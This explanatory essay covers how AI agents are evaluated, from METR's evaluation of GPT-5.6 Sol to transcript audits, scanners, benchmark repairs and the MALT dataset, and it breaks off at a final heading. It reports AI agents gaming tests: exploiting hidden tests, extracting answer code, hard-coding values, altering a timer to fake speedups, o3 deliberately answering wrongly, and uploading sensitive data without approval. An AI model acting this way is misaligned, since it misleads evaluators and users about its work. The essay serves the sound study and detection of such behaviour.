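# Reading transcripts and isolating causes: how human review and narrow probes complement broad evaluations of AI agents, and what they cost

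## What an agent evaluation records and what its score leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools, such as a command line or a web browser. It reads files, runs programs, takes in the results and tries again, sometimes for thousands of steps. Developers and outside testers compare agents mainly through broad evaluations, which put agents through many tasks, usually across many models, and summarise the results as success rates. Most of these evaluations give an outcome score, which is a grade for the final result alone. The steps that led to the result are kept only in the transcript, the stored record of one run, also called a log or a trace. Researchers who want to know how an agent reached its result, or why it failed, have to read the transcript or set up an experiment.

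### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, about a model that OpenAI had not yet released. METR ran the model on its standard suite of software tasks, and the results from the same runs differed greatly depending on how METR treated the cases in which the model cheated. Cheating here means raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids, which many researchers call reward hacking. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected such attempts more often than with any public model it had tested in the same setup.

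| What METR did with detected cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted them as failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to express benchmark results in human terms. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and for most tasks METR takes the geometric mean of their successful completion times as the task's length. The agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from length. If a task takes people t hours, the agent's predicted chance of success is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how steeply the curve falls and h, the time horizon, is the task length at which the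 predicted chance is 50%. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent's chance of success on a particular task of that length can also be far from 50%. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

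The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ so widely because the cheating affected long tasks, and the suite has few of them. The suite, released in January, has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Only five take 16 hours or more, according to an article in The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Once METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several informative long tasks, which means that every run on those tasks contained a detected attempt. With so little data to constrain the curve at long durations, the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR says on its own page that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Two of the three estimates exceed 16 hours, as does the upper end of the interval around the lowest one.

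METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The standard method's 11.3 hours could be too low, because the agent might have solved some tasks honestly if there had been no exploit, or too high, because some cheating might have gone undetected. METR still concluded from the long-run trend and other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI a right to review the post, and it reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

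All three figures also depend on people reading the runs. METR launches six independent runs of each task, around 1,000 in all. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag more by hand. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change their grades. A published time horizon therefore depends on transcript reading as well as automatic grading, and for GPT-5.6 Sol the reading changed the estimate by a factor of more than twenty.

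### One run from start to finish

Those reviewers read the record of a run, which *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides into inputs, execution and outputs. The paper's worked example is τ-Bench Airline, a test in which the agent handles customer service for an airline. A run of this test is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

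Before the agent acts, the benchmark supplies the task: a policy document on cancellations and refunds, a database of reservations, instructions for a simulated customer (another language model), and an answer key that lists the correct actions. The scaffold, which is the software around the agent's model, supplies prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. The company that provides the model may add its own system prompt. The harness is the infrastructure that hosts the environment, tracks calls to the model and handles grading. In practice, these parts overlap. Some benchmarks come with their own scaffold, and some providers build tool use into their interfaces, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what text the agent received.

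Suppose the simulated customer wants to cancel a ticket and the policy forbids it. The model writes a reasoning chain, the text in which it works towards an action or an answer. Then it calls a tool to fetch the reservation. The database returns a record or an error message, which the scaffold feeds back to the model for the next step. The agent refuses, and the customer pleads, invents a reason and asks for an exception. The agent either holds to the policy or makes another tool call, this time changing the database. The loop runs until the agent ends it or it reaches a step limit, a timeout or a cost cap.

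The run ends with a submission, which on τ-Bench is mostly the set of actions the agent took. A grader compares it with the answer key. Other benchmarks use unit tests, text matching or a language model as judge. The result is usually just pass or fail. An agent that cancelled the ticket at once because it misread the record gets the same zero as one that knew the rule but gave in after four rounds of pleading, though an airline would fix the two faults in quite different ways.

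A later reader can tell such cases apart only if the transcript holds the relevant parts:

| Part of the transcript | Where it comes from | What the reader needs it for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task instructions and constraints | Benchmark | Deciding whether a shortcut broke a rule |
| Tool list, prompts, stopping rules, budgets | Scaffold | Seeing whether the agent lacked a tool or ran out of time |
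| System prompt | Model provider | Finding instructions that conflict with the task |
| Reasoning chain and other text from the model | Model | Following what the agent considered before it acted |
| Tool calls, results, error messages, changes of state | Model and environment | Locating the step at which the run went wrong |
| Submission, with the grader's input, criteria and decision | Model and grader | Checking whether the grade fits the work |

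How much of this record a reader needs depends on the question. Kirgis and colleagues point out that someone looking for capable actions inside failed runs may need only the execution loop, but nobody can classify cheating without the full instructions, because the same act can be clever in one task and forbidden in another. They also want the grader's record kept, since a brittle matching rule or an inconsistent judge can produce a misleading grade even when the agent's behaviour is clear.

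The reasoning chain is the part of the record most often missing. Developers sometimes withhold it or release only a summary, though OpenAI gave METR access to the raw text for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. The chain may reveal the model's intentions before any tool call reflects them. Its faithfulness, meaning how fully it reports what determined the model's action, is a separate question.

### From a score to a decision

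People use benchmark scores to decide whether to release a model, buy it or give it access to a customer database. Kirgis and colleagues break that use into three inferences: from the score to the agent's capability, from capability to usefulness in practice, and from capability to safe deployment. They developed this scheme by reading hundreds of transcripts from public benchmarks and comparing the faults they found with reports from METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government testing bodies. The faults catalogued in their position paper show that each inference does fail in real evaluations, but the paper gives no general failure rate.

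A score can overstate an agent's capability. On SWE-Bench, where agents are given real bugs to fix in public codebases, some agents searched the version history and found a later state of the code. Web-browsing agents that were meant to research factual questions instead found the benchmark's own dataset online and copied the answers. Finding the answers takes some skill, but not the skill the benchmark was designed to measure. Scores may also be inflated more for some models than for others. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built CheatBench to measure how often models take such shortcuts, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives its results as 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok. If differences of that size carry over to ordinary benchmarks, a ranking by success rate partly reflects how often each model cheats.

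Scores can also be too low, and this gets less attention than it should. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% merely by installing Python packages that the default setup lacked. The UK AI Security Institute found that it had underestimated models on another cybersecurity test because some of them refused the task, outright or by quietly ceasing to engage with it, and the grader counted refusals as failures. A scoring bug in one of METR's task sets cost Claude Sonnet 4.5 16% of its measured performance. Stranger is a case from Apollo Research, in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that a good result on physics questions would bring a penalty and that it should therefore answer wrongly on purpose. In all of these the outcome score was the same as for an agent that could not do the task. (Benchmark tasks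 with wrong answer keys produce the same effect.)

A score that measures capability correctly may still predict usefulness badly. Researchers at METR found that the maintainers of the projects behind SWE-Bench would reject nearly half of the solutions that pass its tests, often because the code was hard to read or didn't meet the project's own standards. On τ-Bench Airline, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved roughly the same share of tasks in all of five attempts. But on the 13 sound tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thirteen tasks is a small sample, but real customers also press agents to break policy, and the overall score did not show this difference.

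The time horizon has the same weakness. One of its main authors warned in a METR note on the measure's limits (2026) that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can delegate tasks of that length, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The writer Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google put the horizon on real research work far below what the benchmark trend implies. This is one commentator's reconstruction from figures the two companies chose to publish, and the size of the gap is uncertain. METR has since moved its own tests closer to real research work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports on new evaluations that include much longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design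 a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Safety is separate from capability and usefulness, because an agent can do damage on the way to a correct result. A study of web agents that worked under a policy document found that nearly 40% of the successful tasks involved a violation of the policy. Failures also vary in severity, yet a coding agent that stops at a syntax error and one that deletes a whole branch of the codebase both score zero. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports a figure from outside the benchmarks, taken from OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI replayed its employees' real coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, and in about 1 in 400 of them the model did something that "a reasonable user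 would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. That rate could be ten times higher or lower for a model with the same time horizon of 11 hours.

### Reading and experiment

In a human audit, people systematically read transcripts and label what they find against written criteria. This can show what the agent did to reach its result, including things nobody had thought to look for. A scanner is an automatic check over transcripts, either a text search or a language model that applies a rubric (written conditions that decide whether a behaviour is present). It can measure how often a known behaviour occurs across more transcripts than people could read. Both human reviewers and scanners sometimes miss real faults and flag sound transcripts. Sensitivity is the share of real faults they catch, and specificity is the share of sound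 transcripts they leave unflagged. In METR's procedure, a missed cheat stays in the data as a success, while a false flag that survives review turns an honest success into a failure.

A narrow probe is a small experiment that changes one suspected cause, holds the rest fixed and measures the effect. Its purpose is to find the root cause, the condition whose removal would have changed the outcome or the behaviour. In METR's evaluation, the instructions given to the model are an obvious candidate. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, and Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench researcher, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes curbs cheating. Every run of a given task used the same instructions, so reading the existing transcripts can't settle how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating came from the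 wording. Rerunning those tasks with only that sentence added could show how much difference it makes.

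## The case for broad benchmarks with better tasks and graders

There is a good case for putting effort into better benchmarks instead of reading transcripts and running experiments, because users mainly care about results. A company that gives an agent a bug to fix wants the bug fixed, and has little reason to care whether the agent found it in the first file it opened or the fortieth. An outcome score directly measures whether the bug was fixed, while a transcript requires interpretation, and two readers may disagree about what the agent was doing.

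Automatic grading also costs almost nothing to repeat once somebody has written the tests, and it applies the same standard to every model.

Having more tasks also makes a benchmark more precise. If an agent succeeds on a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a success rate of 50%, this is 2.2 percentage points for 500 tasks and 11 points for 20. Someone who reads 20 transcripts from each of two agents has almost no chance of detecting a five-point difference in their success rates. A benchmark of 500 tasks has a fair chance, particularly when both agents attempt the same tasks. But adding tasks does not correct errors caused by faulty ones.

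On this view, evaluators should correct wrong tasks. Correcting a wrong answer key improves every later evaluation that uses the task and lets evaluators report the score without commentary, whereas noticing the error in a transcript improves only one report.

### What HAL found with scores and with transcripts

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) shows how much can be learned from outcome scores at scale. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes software that runs agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. The team tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total, or a little under $2 each.

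Kapoor and colleagues could not have reached their main findings by reading a handful of transcripts. For one finding, they compared low or zero reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts, with high effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of them, accuracy at the high setting was equal or lower. In their abstract, they describe higher effort as "reducing accuracy" in most runs, but the 21 include ties. Most of the evaluations were also single runs, because repeating them would have cost too much. If effort made no difference, a result this lopsided would still occur about one time in five, and more often once ties count. This is decent evidence that more reasoning didn't reliably help these models, all from 2025, but weak evidence that it hurt them.

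Other findings can help buyers choose a model. The most expensive model gave the best accuracy for its cost on only one of the nine benchmarks, while the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was an efficient choice on seven. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, OpenAI's small model o4-mini scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 30%, a difference of about three tasks, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. In the later conference version of the same paper, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) give both models 30%.

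Kapoor and colleagues also examined transcripts, but the full set comes to 2.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far more than people could read. So they used Docent, a scanner that runs on language models, on 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks, about a tenth of the total. They began with simple questions about each benchmark. Their rubrics covered broken instructions, failed tool calls, self-correction, checking of results, obstacles in the environment, and shortcuts. People then examined a sample of the transcripts that Docent had flagged. From this sample they could estimate how many flags were wrong, but not how many faults Docent missed.

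On AssistantBench, a test of web research, Docent found eight cases in which the agent had found the benchmark's answers online. Some agents on two science benchmarks hard-coded plausible values to pass the tests. Some agents booking flights used the wrong credit card. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Kapoor and colleagues could not tell how many of those failures the obstacles caused. To find out, they would have had to save the state of the run at each obstacle, fix the problem and continue from there, but they lacked the budget.

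The most serious discovery was that an agent in τ-Bench Airline's official repository had a prompt containing worked examples, some of which came from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 running this agent when the Docent analysis revealed the problem, and they threw out all of its results.

A supporter of better benchmarks can accept nearly all of this, because most of these faults are easy to fix. The maintainers can take the test examples out of the prompt, block the page that holds the answers and install the missing file. Detecting the use of the wrong credit card takes more work, since the grader would have to check the payment as well as the booking. On this view, transcripts serve to debug the benchmark, and the score is enough on its own once the bugs are fixed.

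### Repairs by hand

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, offer something close to a manual for such repairs, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They drew it up from a survey of 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience of building benchmarks. In their terms, an evaluation is rigorous if two conditions hold:

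- Task validity: an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability that the benchmark is meant to measure.
- Outcome validity: the grader passes the result if and only if the agent completed the task.

Both conditions can fail in either direction.

Most of the checklist is practical advice for developers, such as clearing leftover data between tasks, keeping the answers out of the agent's reach and freezing the environment at release. KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics chips, left correct answers in the chip's memory, where agents could read them. The advice on graders varies by type. A grader that searches for a phrase must handle the word "not" and agents that list every possible answer. A grader that compares the final state of a database should also check records that the agent had no reason to change, which would catch some kinds of damage done during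 the task.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. On τ-Bench Airline, an agent that returned empty responses scored 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. It passed some tasks because the simulated customers ask for things that the policy forbids, so an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test that was still in development, cut the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

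SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, has been repaired more often than most benchmarks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced the first large repair. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, with three engineers per problem, and OpenAI kept 500. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the repaired set and recommended a newer, harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced the same switch for the center's public dashboard. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro and retracted the recommendation.

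| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 (public part) |
| Tasks that OpenAI reviewed closely | 138 that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 that an automatic filter flagged, using the instructions, the tests and models' attempts |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task, with a further team to re-check each reported fault | Five engineers per task; separately, AI agents whose findings a researcher judged |
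| Tasks found faulty | 59.4% of the 138, or about 16% of the whole set | 249 according to the engineers (34.1% of the whole set), 200 according to the agents and researcher (27.4%) |

Many of the faults were tests that required something the task never mentioned. In one SWE-bench Verified problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description doesn't include that name, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs that the original programmers fixed together, but the task describes only one of them.

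Neither audit reviewed every task in depth. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reviewed only tasks that o3 often failed, and tests that accept wrong fixes would mostly be in the 362 tasks it did not review. For SWE-bench Pro, the 445 unflagged tasks did not get the deeper review, so OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of tasks are broken could be too low. The engineers named tests that checked too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

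Broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, the leading model passed about 587 tasks and failed 144, so if the engineers were right about the 249 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 105 of them. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes that weak tests failed to catch, and others may be correct work that happened to match a hidden requirement, but the pass rate counts them the same way.

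A benchmark can also become less useful because models have seen the answers in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce the original fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. One of them required a parameter that wasn't requested in the description, but GPT-5.2's reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software introduced it. OpenAI learned this from the transcript, because the task was scored as an ordinary success. The Decoder pointed out that a contaminated benchmark can make rival models look better, so OpenAI may have had a competitive reason to retire SWE-bench Verified.

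Better tests can't undo this kind of exposure, so benchmarks need new tasks, preferably private ones. OpenAI points to its own GDPval, for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the work as a whole. This approach reduces the risk of contamination but gives up the cheap automatic grading that made broad benchmarks attractive.

### Repairs by machine

Finding these faults took OpenAI several large campaigns of human review, so having models do it is appealing. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, built a tool for this called Auto Benchmark Audit. One agent gathers the instructions, tests and other files for a task into a standard format. A second agent inspects them with command-line tools and reports faults in the instructions, the environment or the grading. It cites the evidence for each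 fault and rates its severity, with "major" meaning that the fault makes the task unsolvable.

Wang and colleagues ran the tool, using Claude Opus 4.7, on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged at least one major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, but over 40% in medicine and in safety. People checked 56 of the major findings and agreed fully with 73% and at least partly with 91%. If that sample is typical, the true share may be closer to a fifth, not counting faults the tool missed. The tool independently found only 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had proposed correcting. It also flagged both of the SWE-bench Verified tasks described above without access to OpenAI's post, which is some reassurance that OpenAI's complaints were not just self-interested.

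Removing the flagged tasks changed the ranking of models and raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Removing tasks that were hard but not faulty would also raise the average. Wang and colleagues report a statistical test against that explanation for the extra faults the tool found with transcripts.

The 25.7% comes from the benchmark files alone. On eight benchmarks, Wang and colleagues also gave the tool transcripts of agents attempting the tasks, and it then flagged 8.5% more tasks with a major fault on average. The faults it reported changed more than the number of flagged tasks did. Of the major issues it found with transcripts, it had rated only 53% as major from the files alone. Some problems, such as an environment that has changed since release, appear only when an agent runs the task. Part of the disagreement could be noise, however,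 since a model may report different faults when it audits the same task twice.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler approach, using a tool called BenchGuard. For each task, BenchGuard gives a model the instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment in a single prompt and has it look for contradictions among them. Experts had already reviewed the 102 tasks of ScienceAgentBench over several rounds, yet BenchGuard found 12 faults that the benchmark's authors confirmed. In one task, the agent is supposed to save a list of drugs in SMILES, a chemical notation, but the grading script searches the list for ordinary drug names.

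Tu and colleagues also tried BenchGuard on 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, for which experts had separately corrected 24 faults. Five models together found 20 of the 24, and the best single model found 13. The whole audit cost under $15 and took less than 12 minutes.

They then added evidence from agents' runs. On ScienceAgentBench, this was the agent's program, its grade and the grading log. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each went from finding 7 of the 12 faults to finding 10, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 10 to 11, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 7. On BIXBench they added only summaries of the runs, and the results were mixed. Gemini 3.0 Flash improved from 11 faults to 16, two other models found fewer, and the five models together went from 20 to 21. Tu and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on how informative the added evidence is. The numbers are small, and BenchGuard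 had itself discovered the 12 ScienceAgentBench faults, which inflates its results on that benchmark.

### When an unforeseen success counts

The main objection to relying on better tasks and graders is that designers can't foresee every shortcut. A checklist covers only the faults people have already found, and an auditor that sees only the files has to guess what an agent will try. More capable agents can also try more things. GPT-5.6 Sol found exploits even in tasks from METR, an experienced tester.

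Defenders of outcome scores can reply that an unforeseen success is still a success. If agents got credit only for the methods that designers expected, the benchmark would measure conformity. The test that required the name `get_annotation` had this flaw. Every grader has to accept unforeseen methods but reject unforeseen shortcuts, and loosening a test to allow more methods can also let more shortcuts pass.

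Which side is right depends on whether the method would still work without the benchmark. An agent that fixes a bug in an unusual way has still fixed it for any user. But an agent that copies answers from the benchmark's published dataset, or finds them left in a chip's memory, can't do that when a user brings a new question. GPT-5.2's recall of an obscure parameter falls in between, because it would help a programmer who works on that public codebase but not a company with private code.

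The reply therefore holds best for narrow tasks, where the grader checks everything the user cares about and the environment gives the agent no way to succeed without the skill being tested. It is weaker when agents have web access, or when the question is whether an agent is safe to deploy. Designers can extend the grader to close some of these gaps. For example, the empty agent on τ-Bench Airline would no longer score 38% if the grader also required a proper answer to the customer. But each such extension shifts grading from the agent's final result towards its conduct, until the grader does much of what a scanner does with a transcript.

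Scores can hint that something is wrong. Zhu and colleagues advise developers to investigate when agents keep failing easy tasks, which may be impossible as written, or succeed only on hard ones, which may contain a shortcut. Identifying the shortcut requires looking at what the agent did. Anyone who runs a new model on an old benchmark should read some of the successful runs before publishing the score, because the model may have found a fault that is not yet on any checklist.

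## The case for having people read transcripts

Graders, checklists and keyword searches find only the faults somebody thought of in advance. Researchers who favour human reading argue that a person reading a transcript without such a list can notice behaviour nobody has described yet. They also point out that long, open-ended work, such as a research project, has no answer key, so somebody who knows the field has to judge whether the result is good and where the agent went wrong.

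Failures are often easy to overlook. In tests with *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for systems in which several agents work together, about 75% of failures were silent. The system reported no error and gave a plausible answer that was unusable when someone inspected it. A grader with an answer key can catch such an answer but can't identify what caused it.

Anthropic relies on open-ended reading when it looks for harmful behaviour in models. Its researchers think up deployments where a failure would do damage, simulate them with a tool called Petri, read the transcripts by hand, and publish the most compelling ones as case studies. A case study can show that a behaviour occurs, but not how often.

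### How a human audit works

A human audit turns this kind of reading into a procedure that other people can check. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports an early audit that researchers still build on. It was meant to find out why systems of several cooperating agents often scored barely better than a single agent. The audit involved six expert annotators, seven such systems and more than 200 tasks.

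Auditors first choose which transcripts to read. A random sample lets them estimate how common a fault is, while a sample picked for odd scores turns up more faults but gives misleading rates. Cemri and colleagues used theoretical sampling, a social science method in which researchers choose each new case for what it could add to the categories found so far.

The auditors then note in their own words whatever seems to have gone wrong, without a fixed list. Social scientists call this open coding. On τ-Bench Airline, one note might be "cancels the ticket after the customer mentions a funeral" and another "cancels at the fourth request". When the auditors compare and group their notes, these two might become "gives in to pressure". They keep reading until new transcripts add no new categories, a point called saturation. Cemri and colleagues found 14 failure modes in three groups: system design,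 coordination between agents, and the checking and ending of the task. In one mode, an agent withholds information that another agent needs.

Each category then needs a rubric that settles borderline cases, such as whether an agent gives in to pressure if it offers a voucher instead of a refund, or whether a failed attempt counts. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, deliberately started with a cheating detector that flagged too much. Its staff then read the flagged transcripts by hand and tightened the rubric to remove false alarms.

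Once the rubric exists, at least two people label the same transcripts without seeing each other's answers. The share of transcripts on which they agree can be flattering, because two readers who rarely flag anything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of transcripts on which the readers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each flagged the same number of transcripts as before but picked them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two readers look for cheating in 100 transcripts:

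| | Reader B: cheating | Reader B: clean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reader A: cheating | 10 | 5 |
| Reader A: clean | 5 | 80 |

The two readers agree on 90 of the 100 transcripts, so p_o = 0.90. Each flags 15, so p_e = 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745, and kappa (κ) is 0.155 / 0.255, or about 0.61. Now suppose that each reader flags only five transcripts and they never flag the same one. They still agree on 90 transcripts, so reporting only 90% agreement would hide that they never agreed on a case of cheating. But p_e rises to 0.905, and κ falls to about −0.05.

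Finally, the readers go through their disagreements. Sometimes one of them missed a passage. In other cases the rubric is ambiguous, so they rewrite it and test the new wording on fresh transcripts. Cemri and colleagues did three rounds of labelling, discussed their disagreements and reported a kappa of 0.88. That is high, but it comes from 15 transcripts, and some of the 14 failure modes may have appeared only once or twice. People who have discussed the definitions together will probably also agree more than outsiders who have only read them.

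Other categories have proved harder to judge. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of how well agents coordinate, four experts judged whether agents had grounded their exchanges, for example by confirming facts before relying on them. Their agreement was only 0.398 on Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two readers. Values from different studies aren't strictly comparable, because kappa also depends on how common the fault is, but this gap is large. A high kappa also doesn't mean the labels are correct, since two readers can overlook the same fault.

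The categories from an audit done by hand can be useful long after the systems it examined are out of date, because later researchers can apply them automatically. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), researchers gave Cemri and colleagues' 14 failure definitions unchanged to a small OpenAI model and had it label conversations from before and after a new kind of training. The share of conversations with coordination failures fell from 67.8% to 62.0%, while the share with specification and system design failures stayed at about 88%.

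The list has gaps, though. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a case in which agents seeking consensus anchored on a midpoint, which doesn't fit cleanly under any single entry. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer taxonomy focused on communication, but it draws only on runs that ended in a wrong answer. It therefore can't show what went wrong in successful runs, where a score is most likely to mislead.

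### MALT: transcripts with known labels

METR had begun to use language models as scanners in its evaluations but had no reliably labeled transcripts to test them on. It therefore built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset drawn from runs of 21 models on 403 tasks, mostly in software and research (METR, 2025).

| Transcripts in MALT | Number | Did a person review them? |
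| --- | --- | --- |
| Unprompted runs with a labelled behaviour, such as cheating or giving up early | 171 | Yes |
| Runs in which METR told the model to misbehave | 1,505 | Yes |
| Benign runs | 1,014 | Yes |
| Presumed benign runs | 8,229 | No |

METR found the unprompted cases of cheating through anomalous scores, searches for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and some automatic classification. A person reviewed each case before it entered the dataset. The reviewers started with labels for cheating and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). As they read, they added labels for behaviour they hadn't planned for, such as hard-coding solutions and reasoning about being in a test.

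They found no severe sandbagging in the ordinary runs. To create examples, METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and used another model to delete mentions of that instruction from the reasoning chains. METR warns that these examples are often obvious, so a scanner that catches them may still miss subtler cases.

In one transcript, an agent that was supposed to speed up a piece of code instead altered the clock so that the measured time was a thousandth of the real time. The scanner, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave this run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and stated that the agent had not manipulated any timers. METR could count this as a miss because it had a label that didn't depend on the scanner.

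MALT also gives some support to open reading. From the transcripts that people reviewed, METR estimates that 6% of the unreviewed "benign" transcripts are mislabelled. That would be about 490 transcripts, nearly three times the 171 unprompted cases in the dataset. Some of the behaviour in them may be harmless, since METR's labels include behaviour such as brute-forcing an answer. Still, the searches flagged none of these transcripts, and apparently only reading them would show what they contain. METR cautions that the frequencies in MALT do not show how often models misbehave in general, because METR looked hardest where it expected to find misbehaviour.

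### Maintainers judge patches that passed the tests

Human reviewers can also judge the finished work, which requires expertise. In a study for METR, Whitfill, Wu, Becker and Rush (2026) found that project maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests. They asked four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches (proposed changes to the code) by five models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged years earlier. They weren't told who or what had written each patch. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

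The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had once accepted all of them. METR therefore expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of this baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. The tests still passed more of the models' work than the maintainers accepted, but the adjustment reduced the average gap from 35 percentage points to 24.

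Reviewers rejected some patches for style, but others because they broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug despite passing the tests. The reasons for rejection also showed that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, a difference the pass rate doesn't capture.

The size of the gap depends on METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption on 27 of the benchmark's problems and found one where the tests had rejected a valid patch, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate of one in ten. If the overly strict tests that OpenAI found in its audits reject more valid patches than METR's check suggested, the true gap is smaller. METR also stresses that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The study is good evidence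 that passing the tests doesn't make a patch ready to merge, but it doesn't show that the agents couldn't have written a better one.

The 68% figure also shows that one expert's accept-or-reject verdict is quite noisy. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so their disagreements with the earlier decisions were mostly over final details. Because the maintainers saw patches rather than transcripts, they could say what was wrong with the code but not how the agent came to write it.

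### Open-world evaluations

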